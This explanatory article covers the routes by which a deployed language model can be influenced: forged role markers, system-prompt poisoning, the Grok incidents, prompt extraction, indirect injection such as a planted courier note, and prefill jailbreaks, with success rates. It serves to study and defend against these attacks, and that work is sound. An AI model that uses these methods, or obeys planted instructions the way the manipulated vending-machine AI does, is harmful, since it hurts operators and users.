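# How a deployed language model can be influenced other than through the chat prompt

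## What a deployed model takes in besides the user's message

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. A company that deploys one adds a server to receive requests, a fixed format for conversations, settings that control how the model chooses each word and, often, a second model that screens inputs and outputs. The user's message is one of several inputs, and other people control most of the rest.

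Four parties can influence a deployed model. The provider serves the model, the operator is the business that builds a product on it, and the user is the person who uses the product. A third party is anyone else whose text, image or file reaches the model, such as the writer of a web page that the product fetches. An entry point, or route, is any input or setting through which one of these parties can change what the model does. Security engineers call the places where an outsider can supply input to a system its attack surface.

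### A refund request, field by field

Suppose a lamp shop runs a support assistant on a provider's model. A customer writes that her lamp arrived cracked, attaches a photo and asks for a refund. The shop's software puts this into a request and sends it through the provider's API, the interface through which an operator's program calls the model. The table below shows the request after the software has looked up the order, using the fields in Anthropic's API reference page, *Create a Message*.

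| Part of the request | In the shop's case | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The name of the model that will answer | Operator, from the provider's list |
| System prompt | The returns policy, the tone to take, a rule that large refunds go to a member of staff | Operator |
| Latest message | The customer's question | User |
| Image | The photo of the lamp | User |
| Earlier turns | The customer's greeting and the assistant's reply | Operator's software sends them again |
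| Tool definitions and tool choice | Descriptions of an order lookup and a refund function | Operator |
| Tool result | The order record, with the courier's delivery note | Operator's software sends it, but the courier, a third party, wrote the note |
| Start of the reply | Empty here | Operator, if the provider allows it |
| Sampling settings | Left at their defaults | Operator, if the provider allows it |
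| Thinking and effort | How much the model reasons before it answers | Operator |
| Output format | Ordinary prose | Operator |
| Length limit and stop sequences | A ceiling of 500 tokens and no stop sequence | Operator |
| User identifier | An opaque code for the customer's account | Operator |

A few more fields deal with capacity, region, caching and streaming. Some other APIs accept a logit bias, a number that makes a chosen token more or less likely.

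The customer wrote very little of this. She sees neither the system prompt nor the order record, and may not know that either exists. The shop may not know everything the model receives either. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI reserves the right to insert its own system messages, and the operator may not know that they exist or what they contain.

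Earlier turns of the conversation are an easily overlooked input. According to Anthropic's *Messages examples*, the API is stateless (it keeps nothing between calls), so the operator's software resends the whole conversation each time. The operator can include assistant turns in that history that the model didn't write.

### From separate messages to one sequence of tokens

The network receives the policy, the question and the courier's note in a single sequence. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains a widely used library for running open models, explains that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, as every model of its type does. A token is a word or a piece of a word, which a program called the tokenizer converts into a number from a fixed vocabulary.

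The chat template is the fixed format that uses marker tokens to combine the separate messages into that one sequence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines these tokens as reserved vocabulary entries with a structural meaning but no linguistic one. For the lamp shop, the sequence would typically start with a marker for the system role, the returns policy, and a marker that closes that part. Then come a marker that opens the user's turn, the customer's words, and so on, ending with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without that last marker, some models will continue the customer's message instead of answering it. The photo enters the same input through an encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors of the kind the model computes from text tokens. Sound enters in a similar way.

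Templates are not interchangeable. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models fine-tuned from Mistral-7B with different markers, each of which would perform far worse with the other's markers. Google's Gemma 2 has no system role in its template, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) tested it without the system prompt used for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

Roles exist so that the model can give some text more weight than other text. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of operators (which it calls "developers"), then the user's. Tool output, quoted text, images and the assistant's own earlier messages come last, with no authority of their own. Models are trained to follow this ranking, but nothing in the sequence of tokens enforces it. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

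*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating how much of a role's authority rests on the marker itself. The experiment placed forged role markers inside a tool result. A forged marker can reach the model either as the single reserved token that marks real turns or as a string of ordinary word pieces. Both decode to identical text, and the server's tokenizer determines which one the model receives. The experiment kept the text fixed, changed only the encoding, and controlled for the extra tokens that the word pieces use. On Llama-3.1, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS-36B, switching from the reserved token to word pieces cut the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points.

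On a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, the drop was only 8 points, because the model still recognised the forged turn from its wording when it reasoned about it. So a turn's authority depends much more on the marker in some models than in others. Zhan and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In every pair, the tuned version showed the stronger preference for the reserved marker, which suggests that the marker's influence comes from chat training. Whoever runs the server can therefore defend against forged turns by encoding markers as ordinary text, and the attacker cannot interfere with this. However, in 33 of the 67 distinct tokenizer configurations that the team found among popular chat models, the usual option for doing so does not cover the markers around tool output.

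### From tokens to a reply

The network processes the sequence and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. Suppose the reply so far reads "I'm sorry the lamp arrived" and only three continuations are possible, "cracked", "broken" and "late", with logits of 3, 2 and −1. The server converts the logits into probabilities, here about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and draws one token under the sampling settings. It adds that token to the sequence and runs the network again. The loop stops when the model produces an end marker, when a stop sequence appears or when the reply reaches the length limit. The server enforces this limit from outside the model, and Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model never receives the number.

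This is next-token prediction, and one expression describes each step of it:

P_M(next token | x, y)

Here M is the model, x is everything in the sequence before the reply, and y is the reply so far. The expression also shows where each route enters. System prompts, tool results, images and sound change x. A prefill, which is text the caller writes into the start of the reply, changes y, and the formula treats it the same as words the model produced. Decoding settings change what the server does with the network's scores without changing how the network calculates them. Fine-tuning data and direct edits to the weights change M.

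Fine-tuning resembles ordinary conversation in that the training examples are conversations. Hugging Face advises formatting them with the same chat template before training. Each example adjusts the weights slightly to make its reply more probable after similar requests.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, also works by changing probabilities. According to *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), this training often makes a model assign high probability to refusal tokens immediately after a harmful prompt. The safeguard is therefore strongest at the first few words of the reply. It depends on y being empty when generation starts and on M staying as the developer left it.

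A provider can run an external classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. For example, Anthropic ships Claude Opus 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity requests. A provider can also block a way of influencing the model. Claude Opus 5 returns an error if the caller supplies a prefill or changes the sampling settings from their defaults. Neither measure is guaranteed once the weights are released, because anyone who runs the model on their own machine decides what runs around it.

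### Misuse and hijack

An attack through any of these routes can be misuse, in which the person who controls the route tries to get output that the rules forbid, or a hijack, in which someone else attacks the user or the operator.

An operator who writes a system prompt to get weapons instructions out of the model is misusing it. So is a lamp-shop customer who talks the assistant into a refund that the policy excludes, because she controls her own message, even though only the shop is harmed. An instruction in a courier's note that the assistant reads, telling it to send the refund to another account, is a hijack because neither the shop nor the customer wrote it and one of them will lose money.

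People can often use the same route to influence a model they use themselves or one that someone else uses. A user may upload an image to try to get a forbidden request past the model's training, or may unknowingly forward an image in which a stranger has planted instructions. A fine-tuning customer may try to train the model to stop refusing requests, or may unknowingly collect training data that contains harmful examples added by someone else. With open weights, one person may edit a model for private use, while another may upload an altered copy for strangers to download.

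OpenAI draws nearly the same line in its list of risks. It puts damage the model does by obeying a user or an operator under "harmful instructions", and cases where a third party misleads the model, say through text hidden in a website, under "misaligned goals". To deal with harmful instructions, OpenAI relies on hard rules that neither users nor developers can override, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. To keep third parties from misleading the model, it tries to train the model to ignore instructions in tool output, quoted text and images unless someone with authority has told it to follow them.

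Refusal training does little to protect the lamp shop from the courier, because issuing refunds is a legitimate part of the assistant's job and the hijacked request looks harmless. Restricting the refund function would help more, for example by allowing refunds only to the card the customer used. That restriction holds even if the model follows the note. Training a model to distrust tool output doesn't help against an operator intent on misuse, because the operator can put instructions directly in the system prompt. Against such an operator, the provider has to rely on refusals, external classifiers and account monitoring. Anthropic says it may use the identifier in the last row of the request to help detect abuse.

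### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of misuse and of hijack both report an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests for which an attack produced the forbidden output. Each study uses its own judge and threshold to decide what counts as success. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the model calls a tool that the attacker named. Struppek and colleagues count it as successful when two judge models both rate the answer as strong practical help with a harmful request, at 0.8 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. The success rates from these two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

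Even studies that test for the same kind of output can be impossible to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, go through the reasons, and the number of tries is the most damaging. They re-examine a study by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 0.89 for a method that varies the decoding settings, against 0.31 for an older method that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. The newer method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the one that scored highest. The older method got a single response. If an attack works with probability p on one try, it works at least once in K independent tries with probability

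1 − (1 − p)^K

When p is only 0.01 and K is 392, this comes to 0.98. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost all the decoding settings. They also gave the smaller model a different set of harmful requests, fifty times each and without any attack, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. A sophisticated attack with a best-of-fifty rate of 85% would have added only two percentage points.

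The judge adds its own error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. A study can then expect to report a success rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues take two equally unsafe systems, both with α at 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 0.60 and the other 0.46, which implies that the judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, against 76% and 16% on the second.

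The same researchers also found questions about how to use adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly forbidden test prompts. They judged that only one of the set's ten prompts on political activity would clearly breach OpenAI's policy if a model answered it, so a high score on such a set is little cause for alarm.

A single study can yield very different rates from the same responses, depending on how they are counted. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 prefill strategies in five variants each. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests against GLM-4.7 and on over 90% against several other models. When any of the 23 strategies could count as a success, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. They also gave the models the same number of tries without a prefill. Counted the same way, an updated DeepSeek-R1 produced harmful answers to 83% of the requests, so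 the figure with prefills would by itself greatly overstate the prefill's effect. Comparing two conditions within one study, with the same judge and equal tries, gives far better evidence than comparing results from two papers.

### The routes compared

The routes also differ in how long an attack lasts. The server keeps nothing between calls, so a change to x or y normally ends with the request, unless the application resends the text as part of the history. A poisoned delivery note that is resent this way can keep affecting a conversation long after the lookup that fetched it. A change to M lasts until someone replaces the model.

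| Route | What is under control | Who controls it | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Instructions ahead of the conversation | Provider, operator | One request, though the application usually sends it every time |
| Tool results and fetched text | Material that the application adds | Operator, third party | One request, plus later ones that carry the text |
| Text in the assistant's turn | Earlier replies, or the start of the next one | Operator; anyone who runs open weights | One request, plus later ones that carry the text |
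| Decoding settings | Adjustments to the scores and the draw of each token | Operator; anyone who runs open weights | One request |
| Images and sound | Input that reaches the model through an encoder | User, operator, third party | One request, plus later ones that carry the file |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples that shift the weights | Provider, operator, or a third party whose data they use | Persists in the fine-tuned model |
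| Weights | The parameters themselves | Provider; with open weights, anyone who downloads them | Persists in the altered copy and in copies of it |

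## System prompts and the other instructions an application supplies

The lamp shop's returns policy is text in the same sequence as the customer's complaint, and it outweighs the complaint only because of the model's chat training. Since no hard barrier separates the roles, a model can confuse them. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes a newer kind of system message that an application can insert partway through a conversation. Most Claude models that accept these messages will follow one placed directly after a tool result. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may ignore it, because Anthropic trained them to resist instructions that arrive through tool results, and they can mistake the operator's message for such an instruction.

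### What an operator may change

Operators use the system prompt to set a persona, restrict the subject, fix a format or supply facts that the model lacks. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's own apps use one to tell Claude the date and to ask for code in Markdown, a simple formatting language. An operator can also impose a rule on every database query in a long coding session, or give the model standing permission to use an expensive feature. Anthropic says the operator's instruction takes precedence when it conflicts with the user's wishes. Otherwise, a customer could cancel a shop's refund limit by asking.

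This latitude is a risk because the model can't tell who wrote an instruction. An instruction to steer customers towards store credit looks the same whether the shop's manager or an intruder wrote it. Anthropic limits the latitude by training Claude to resist instructions that appear to work against the user, even in the system role. It also advises operators to state what has changed and not to order the model to ignore the user. This helps against openly hostile instructions, but much less against a false returns address, which looks like any other address.

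### System prompt poisoning

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, studied what happens when an attacker can freely edit the system prompt but can't alter the model or control what later users write. An attacker might get this access through a flaw in the application or in a library it depends on, or by intercepting the traffic between the application and the model. An attacker can also distribute an application or library that already contains the poisoned prompt.

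They define the attack formally. Let s^t be the original system prompt, s^p the poisoned one, and f_M(s, x) the model's response to user message x under system prompt s (here x is only the user's message). Poisoning has occurred if there is a non-empty set X of user messages such that

f_M(s^p, x) ≠ f_M(s^t, x) for every x in X

This definition is loose because X may contain a single message and the new response need not be worse than the old one. A manager who corrects an error in the returns policy would also satisfy it. As Guo and Cai point out, the attack is serious because of the size of X. An application puts the same system prompt at the start of every request, so a single edit to it changes the input for every customer until somebody notices. Customers can't easily notice the change because they never see the prompt. A malicious user message, by contrast, normally affects only the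 conversation that contains it.

Guo and Cai distinguish attacks that make answers less accurate from attacks that make the model produce harmful content, such as phishing links when a user asks for a dentist. All four strategies they tested aim to make answers less accurate.

| Strategy | What the attacker adds to the system prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | A plain instruction that shifts or biases every answer | Highly effective on every model and task |
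| In-context, stateless | Worked examples with wrong answers | Effective on messages that resemble the examples |
| In-context, session-based | The same kind of examples, followed by a few crafted messages early in the conversation | More effective than the stateless version |
| Chain-of-thought | Worked examples with right answers and faulty reasoning | Effective on ordinary models, moderately so on large reasoning models, weak on a small one |

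The tasks were judging the emotion of a sentence, spotting spam, finding vulnerabilities in code, comparing decimal numbers and answering logic questions. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Guo and Cai ran the brute-force strategy on all five tasks and each of the other strategies on three.

The chain-of-thought strategy is the least obvious of the four. In the decimal task, the poisoned examples conclude correctly that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 and that 10.22 is greater than 10.11, but their reasoning treats the digits after the point as a whole number. A model that copies this reasoning will decide that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. Someone who checked only the answers in the examples would find nothing wrong. The large reasoning models sometimes detected that the method made no sense and hesitated, while the small model often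 failed to follow the faulty logic.

In the session-based version, the attacker's early messages spread the error to new subjects. If the poisoned examples give low scores to sentences about sunny days, the attacker can submit a sentence about a picnic on a sunny day, and a later sentence about a picnic will score low even if it doesn't mention the weather. Guo and Cai simulated a session by placing the previous five exchanges before each new question. The method therefore needs an application that carries one person's messages into another person's conversation. A shop assistant that keeps a separate history for each customer would not do this.

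Users could do little to protect themselves. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step did not undo the poisoned logic. In the decimal task, the model recovered only when the user's message spelled out the correct procedure, which the user would have to know already.

The study rates each combination as highly, partly or not effective and gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an operator would lose. The brute-force result is also close to what one would expect from any model that follows instructions. Lowering a score breaks no rule, so refusal training doesn't prevent it, and the attack needed no jailbreak (a technique for getting past that training). Better training is therefore not an obvious remedy. Because an operator may have good reasons to adjust a score, the safeguard has to be control over who can edit the prompt.

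### Grok in May and July 2025

Changes to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that the company xAI runs on the social network X, have twice had effects the public could see. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. The episode lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media.

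xAI said that "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy. The company restored the earlier prompt and promised to publish its system prompts on the public code-sharing site GitHub, tighten its reviews so that individual employees could not make unauthorised changes, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

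The Decoder saw a pattern of political steering. Three months earlier, xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for a prompt change that kept Grok from naming Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, as leading sources of misinformation. On 15 May 2025 Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" on one subject had affected Grok's answers on the other. The evidence for that instruction was a prompt that Grok itself had output, and xAI had not said whether the two episodes were connected.

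A worse incident followed on 8 July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler", praised Hitler and produced antisemitic stereotypes about a surname. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had fed Grok deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

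xAI says it ran ablations, which remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and traced the behaviour to three instructions. Grok was to be blunt without fear of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and stay engaging. As a result, the company says, Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforced whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and said it would publish the new prompt.

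Journalists had already offered another explanation. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a weekend update that told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that line on Tuesday. Before xAI had explained anything, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, cited Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who dated the change to Monday and linked it to a political shift in Grok's answers.

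Both explanations could be true, because both sets of instructions could have been in the prompt at once. xAI's explanation has the advantage of being based on tests of the actual system, while the outsiders inferred theirs from the timing and the published wording. But xAI ran those tests itself, and forgotten code is a less embarrassing cause than a deliberate edit.

On either account, nobody had instructed Grok to praise Hitler. A few general lines about tone and candour changed the probabilities of everything it might say, and the line telling it to match a post's tone also let people posting in the thread influence its reply more. "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts," Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR.

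The promise made in May did not prevent the July incident either. If xAI is right about the cause, the old instructions came in through other code, and reading a published prompt does not reveal instructions added elsewhere. A published prompt may also leave out other influences on the model. The Decoder noted that Grok had stopped criticising Musk and Trump in tests in April 2025, although xAI said the prompt was unchanged. It inferred that the company might also be fine-tuning the model or adjusting its output probabilities.

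### Extraction, and what secrecy protects

The lamp shop's customers can't see its system prompt, but they can ask the model for it. Training a model to decline makes it less likely to recite the prompt but doesn't guarantee that it won't.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated requests for system prompts. They gave a coding agent 28 types of approach, half single questions and half longer conversations, and let it learn which worked on each model. They report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, with 20 attempts per model. Models with private weights took 4.8 turns of conversation on average, compared with 2.4 for open-weight models.

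Zheng and colleagues arrived at the 100% figure by counting an extraction as successful when separate attempts produced sufficiently similar text, because outsiders usually don't know the true prompt. By their own grading, only 2% of the extractions were verbatim. Another 29% gave detailed rules and structure, and 68% gave little beyond the model's identity and generic principles about being helpful and harmless. A model could produce that kind of general description from its training, even without a system prompt. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, which probably didn't come from their prompts, since few providers would put a competitor's name there. The researchers attribute these errors to other companies' outputs in the training data.

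Comparisons with known prompts are better evidence. Zheng and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its instructions, and it returned 6,973 tokens on the first request. For one of its subagents, they compared the extracted text with a copy that others had recovered by reverse-engineering the software. The two scored 0.94 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the prompt xAI had published. For Codex CLI, a coding tool whose prompt is in its public source code, the score was only 0.67.

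The researchers also tested defences on four models, using prompts they knew. Without a defence, the average similarity between the extracted and real prompts was 0.719. An instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average to 0.676, although similarity rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. A long description of known extraction methods, with directions for recognising them, lowered the average to 0.587. No model's score was below 0.5.

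Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that system prompts are harder to extract from more complex applications. They tried an older attack on 150 system prompts, which ranged from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. The attack's results declined as the prompts grew longer and more structured, and declined further when the application hid the model's reasoning and tool calls, as many products do. Their own method, which rebuilds the prompt section by section, does better.

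Li and colleagues also show that similarity scores can be very misleading. One of their example prompts tells an agent to read a calendar and summarise the coming meetings. A text that told the agent to refuse each step scored 59 on BLEU, a measure of shared wording, because it reused most of the sentence. A text with the same meaning in a different format scored 2.5. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an attacker has learned how the application works.

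They propose a more practical measure, the rise in a later attack's success rate when the attacker has the extracted prompt. On this measure, their method beat earlier ones by an average of 6.0% on a chatbot and 30.5% on agents that operate a screen. From a stolen prompt, the attacker can learn which tools exist and when the agent will use them. Zheng and colleagues likewise describe extraction as reconnaissance for a larger attack.

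Secrecy therefore has some value, because it slows an attacker and keeps a competitor from immediately copying months of work. But an operator shouldn't rely on it for anything that would fail if the prompt were disclosed. If the lamp shop's prompt says that refunds above £50 go to a member of staff, a customer who extracts it can ask for £49 to avoid review. This does little harm if the refund function itself enforces the limit and checks the order. Leaking a password in the prompt, however, would do real harm. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its own apps, which would make little sense if the prompts had to be secret to work.

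### Instructions in mid-conversation

Operators used to be able to put their instructions only at the start of the conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error if a system message appears later. Opus 4.8 and most of the newer Claude models accept one, and AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes the feature for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud.

Appending a system message to the end of a conversation avoids the reprocessing that editing the original system prompt would require. A server can store its processing of a conversation's opening and reuse it as long as the opening stays identical, but if the system prompt changes, the server has to process everything again. If the lamp shop's warehouse floods during a chat, for example, the software can append a system message saying that replacements are unavailable, and the model will apply it from then on with the operator's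 authority. Anthropic says that when system messages conflict, the later one overrides both the earlier one and the original system prompt.

Tools can change in the same way. The model uses a tool's definition to decide when and how to call the tool, so the definition also works as an instruction. Beta features let an operator offer or withdraw a tool partway through a conversation, define a new one, or replace a tool's definition from that point on by sending a different one under the same name. Another beta feature limits a system message to the current turn. The model stops receiving the message once a later user message or tool result arrives, although the message stays in the request's history.

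All this gives an attacker who controls the application's code less new power than it may seem to, because they could already rewrite the system prompt, the tools and most of the history before each request. But it does let them be more precise. They can leave the original prompt untouched and wait until a conversation turns to refunds to add an instruction that will override the shop's policy. A team that reviews only the original prompt would miss the added instruction. To know what the model was told, the shop has to log complete requests, including the system messages and tool definitions added along the way.

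According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API attaches a signature to Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning and later checks that everything before that reasoning is unchanged. If the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message differs, the API rejects the request, or drops the affected reasoning if the operator has chosen that. Anthropic says this is meant to prevent anyone from reusing reasoning produced under one set of instructions with a different set, which may be adversarial. The check applies by default to accounts created since 31 August 2026. It doesn't limit what an operator can write in a new system message.

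An honest developer can also accidentally cause harm. Someone who wants the assistant to take the courier's note seriously might copy it into a system message. Anthropic warns against this because it gives text from outside the conversation the operator's authority. The note belongs in a tool result, where the model has at least been trained to treat it with caution.

### Third-party text

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, a file or a tool result, like the one in the courier's note. Unlike misuse of the system prompt, which comes from the operator, it lets an outsider hijack the model without access to the shop's code. The outsider only needs to write in a text field that the software will later fetch.

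Newer models resist prompt injection better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic's report on the model's testing) shows that attackers had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In a separate test of 129 browser scenarios, the rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 alone and zero with two added layers, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. The rate for Claude Sonnet 5 without those layers was 0.93%, so both the surrounding software and the choice of model affect how often attacks succeed.

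A low attack success rate also depends on who is attacking. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. GPT-Red also got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. A later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, though this is a different kind of test from the one that produced the 84% figure. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks in training its models, so the 0.05% figure is weaker evidence of how well the model would resist an attacker with other methods.

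## Text placed in the assistant's own turn

Some providers' APIs let an operator write the first words of the model's reply, called a prefill, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can do the same. Refusal training has most of its effect on the opening of a reply. Because a prefill supplies that opening, it can help whoever controls the request misuse the model.

### How a prefill works

Normally the server draws the first token of the reply from the distribution

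P_M(y₁ | x)

With a prefill of k tokens, the caller fixes ŷ₁ to ŷ_k. The server makes its first draw at position k + 1, from

P_M(y_{k+1} | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷ_k)

Operators have good reasons to use a prefill, such as keeping replies in a fixed format. Suppose the lamp shop wants to turn each complaint into a record for its stock system, written in JSON, a format that puts named fields between braces. If the prompt only instructs the model to do this, the model may begin with a polite sentence, and the stock system will reject the record. If the shop's software starts the reply with an opening brace, the most likely next token is the start of a field name. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* that a prefill can hold a format more consistently than an instruction because models often struggle with several constraints in one prompt, while text already in the reply limits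 what can plausibly follow. The model can still break the format later, for example by leaving out a comma.

An attacker puts a harmful request in x and the beginning of a compliant answer in the reply. Leaving aside replies that open with a refusal and then help anyway, the chance of a harmful answer without a prefill is

P(harmful answer | x) = P(agreement | x) × P(harmful answer | x, agreement)

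Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request by agreeing on 2% of attempts and, once it has agreed, gives a harmful answer 90% of the time. Without a prefill, the request succeeds on 1.8% of attempts. If a prefill supplies the agreement, the same model gives a harmful answer on 90% of attempts. Training that only makes the model less likely to agree doesn't protect against this.

### Why the reply tends to continue

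Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety alignment is "shallow". As Kwon (2026) summarises their argument in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the first few tokens of the output determine whether the model refuses, and an attack that gets past them succeeds. Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, explains why the model then answers, because it teaches a model to continue any text coherently. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, point out that although a refusal may be the most likely response to a harmful request, an answer is plausibly the most likely continuation once the reply begins with agreement.

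Kwon, an independent researcher, studied the internal states of four small open models, of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, to find where refusal fails. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding a few words of agreement after the prompt cut refusals from 100% of harmful prompts to 3%. Kwon also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and scores the request for harm from 0 to 1. The prompts that the attacked model answered scored 0.975 on average, harmful prompts that it refused scored 0.966, and harmless ones 0.055. The probe could therefore still identify the requests as harmful from the model's internal state, even though the model complied with them. This is partly a result of the models' design, because they compute from left to right and text added after the prompt can't alter their state at an earlier token.

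Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the internal signal for harm to the model's state during the reply. The test covered the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal over the first half of these tokens restored refusal on 42% of prompts, about the same as adding it over all of them (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusal on only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at a single opening token restored it on 9%. Kwon had more success adding the full difference between the model's internal state during a normal refusal and its state under attack. This restored refusal on 74% of a fresh set of prompts, while a random change of the same size restored it on none.

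These results fit the shallow account, though no single opening token determines whether the model refuses. However, the second half of an 18-token stretch is still very early in an answer that may run to a thousand words, so the experiment can't show whether a refusal signal would work several paragraphs in.

Kwon also tested whether the prefill works by disabling something the model learned in safety training. Kwon blocked attention, which lets the calculation for one token use earlier tokens, between the first generated tokens and the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, compared with 1% when Kwon blocked an equal amount of attention to other text. Kwon then did the same to the base model, which has had no safety training. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, and stayed at 64% in the control. A base model has no trained refusal for a prefill to suppress, so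 the prefill seems to work mainly because the model continues whatever text it is given. This makes the weakness hard to train away, because the model needs the same habit of continuing text coherently to be useful.

The prefill also reduced refusals on larger models, from 98% to 24% on one with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% on one with 14 billion. Kwon repeated the base-model experiment at 7 billion parameters and got a similar result. The other causal tests used models with 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, far smaller than most models that companies deploy.

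### The FAR.AI study

Struppek and colleagues at the research institute FAR.AI provide the broadest measurements. They tested their 23 strategies on 50 open-weight models from six developers, using 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An open model with its refusals removed wrote the prefills for 20 of the strategies, and short programs produced those for the other three by scrambling or disguising text. Each strategy had five variants, so they tried each request 115 times. The two judge models were given the request and the reply but not the prefill, so that the attacker's words couldn't count as harmful output.

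The team also sent each request 115 times without a prefill, as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of requests that got an answer both judges rated harmful. The columns for five tries show the best of 23 groups in each condition.

| Model | 5 tries, no prefill | 5 tries, best strategy | 115 tries, no prefill | 115 tries, all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67 | 93 | 93 | 98 |
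| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | 54 | 96 | 83 | 99 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16 | 74 | 16 | 96 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8 | 92 | 9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6 | 87 | 7 | 97 |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct, 235B | 1 | 88 | 1 | 97 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1 | 32 | 1 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in its reasoning | 1 | 17 | 1 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning left empty | 15 | 91 | 30 | 100 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the last column gives almost no evidence about prefills, because repeated attempts without one already succeed on 93% of requests. The large Qwen3-2507 Instruct model is a much clearer test. Without a prefill, it gave a harmful answer to one of 179 requests across all attempts. With the best single strategy, it did so for 88% of them within five attempts. On GLM-4.7, all strategies combined succeed on 22 percentage points more requests than the best one alone, so different prefills work on different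 requests, and a defence that stops the best one may leave most of the risk in place.

How resistant Qwen3-Next Thinking looks depends heavily on the scoring. The best strategy's success rate is at least 88% when scored by either judge alone, compared with 32% when both judges must give the same reply a high score. Struppek and colleagues chose the stricter rule as a conservative lower bound, which it is, but the separate figures are also relevant to the worst case.

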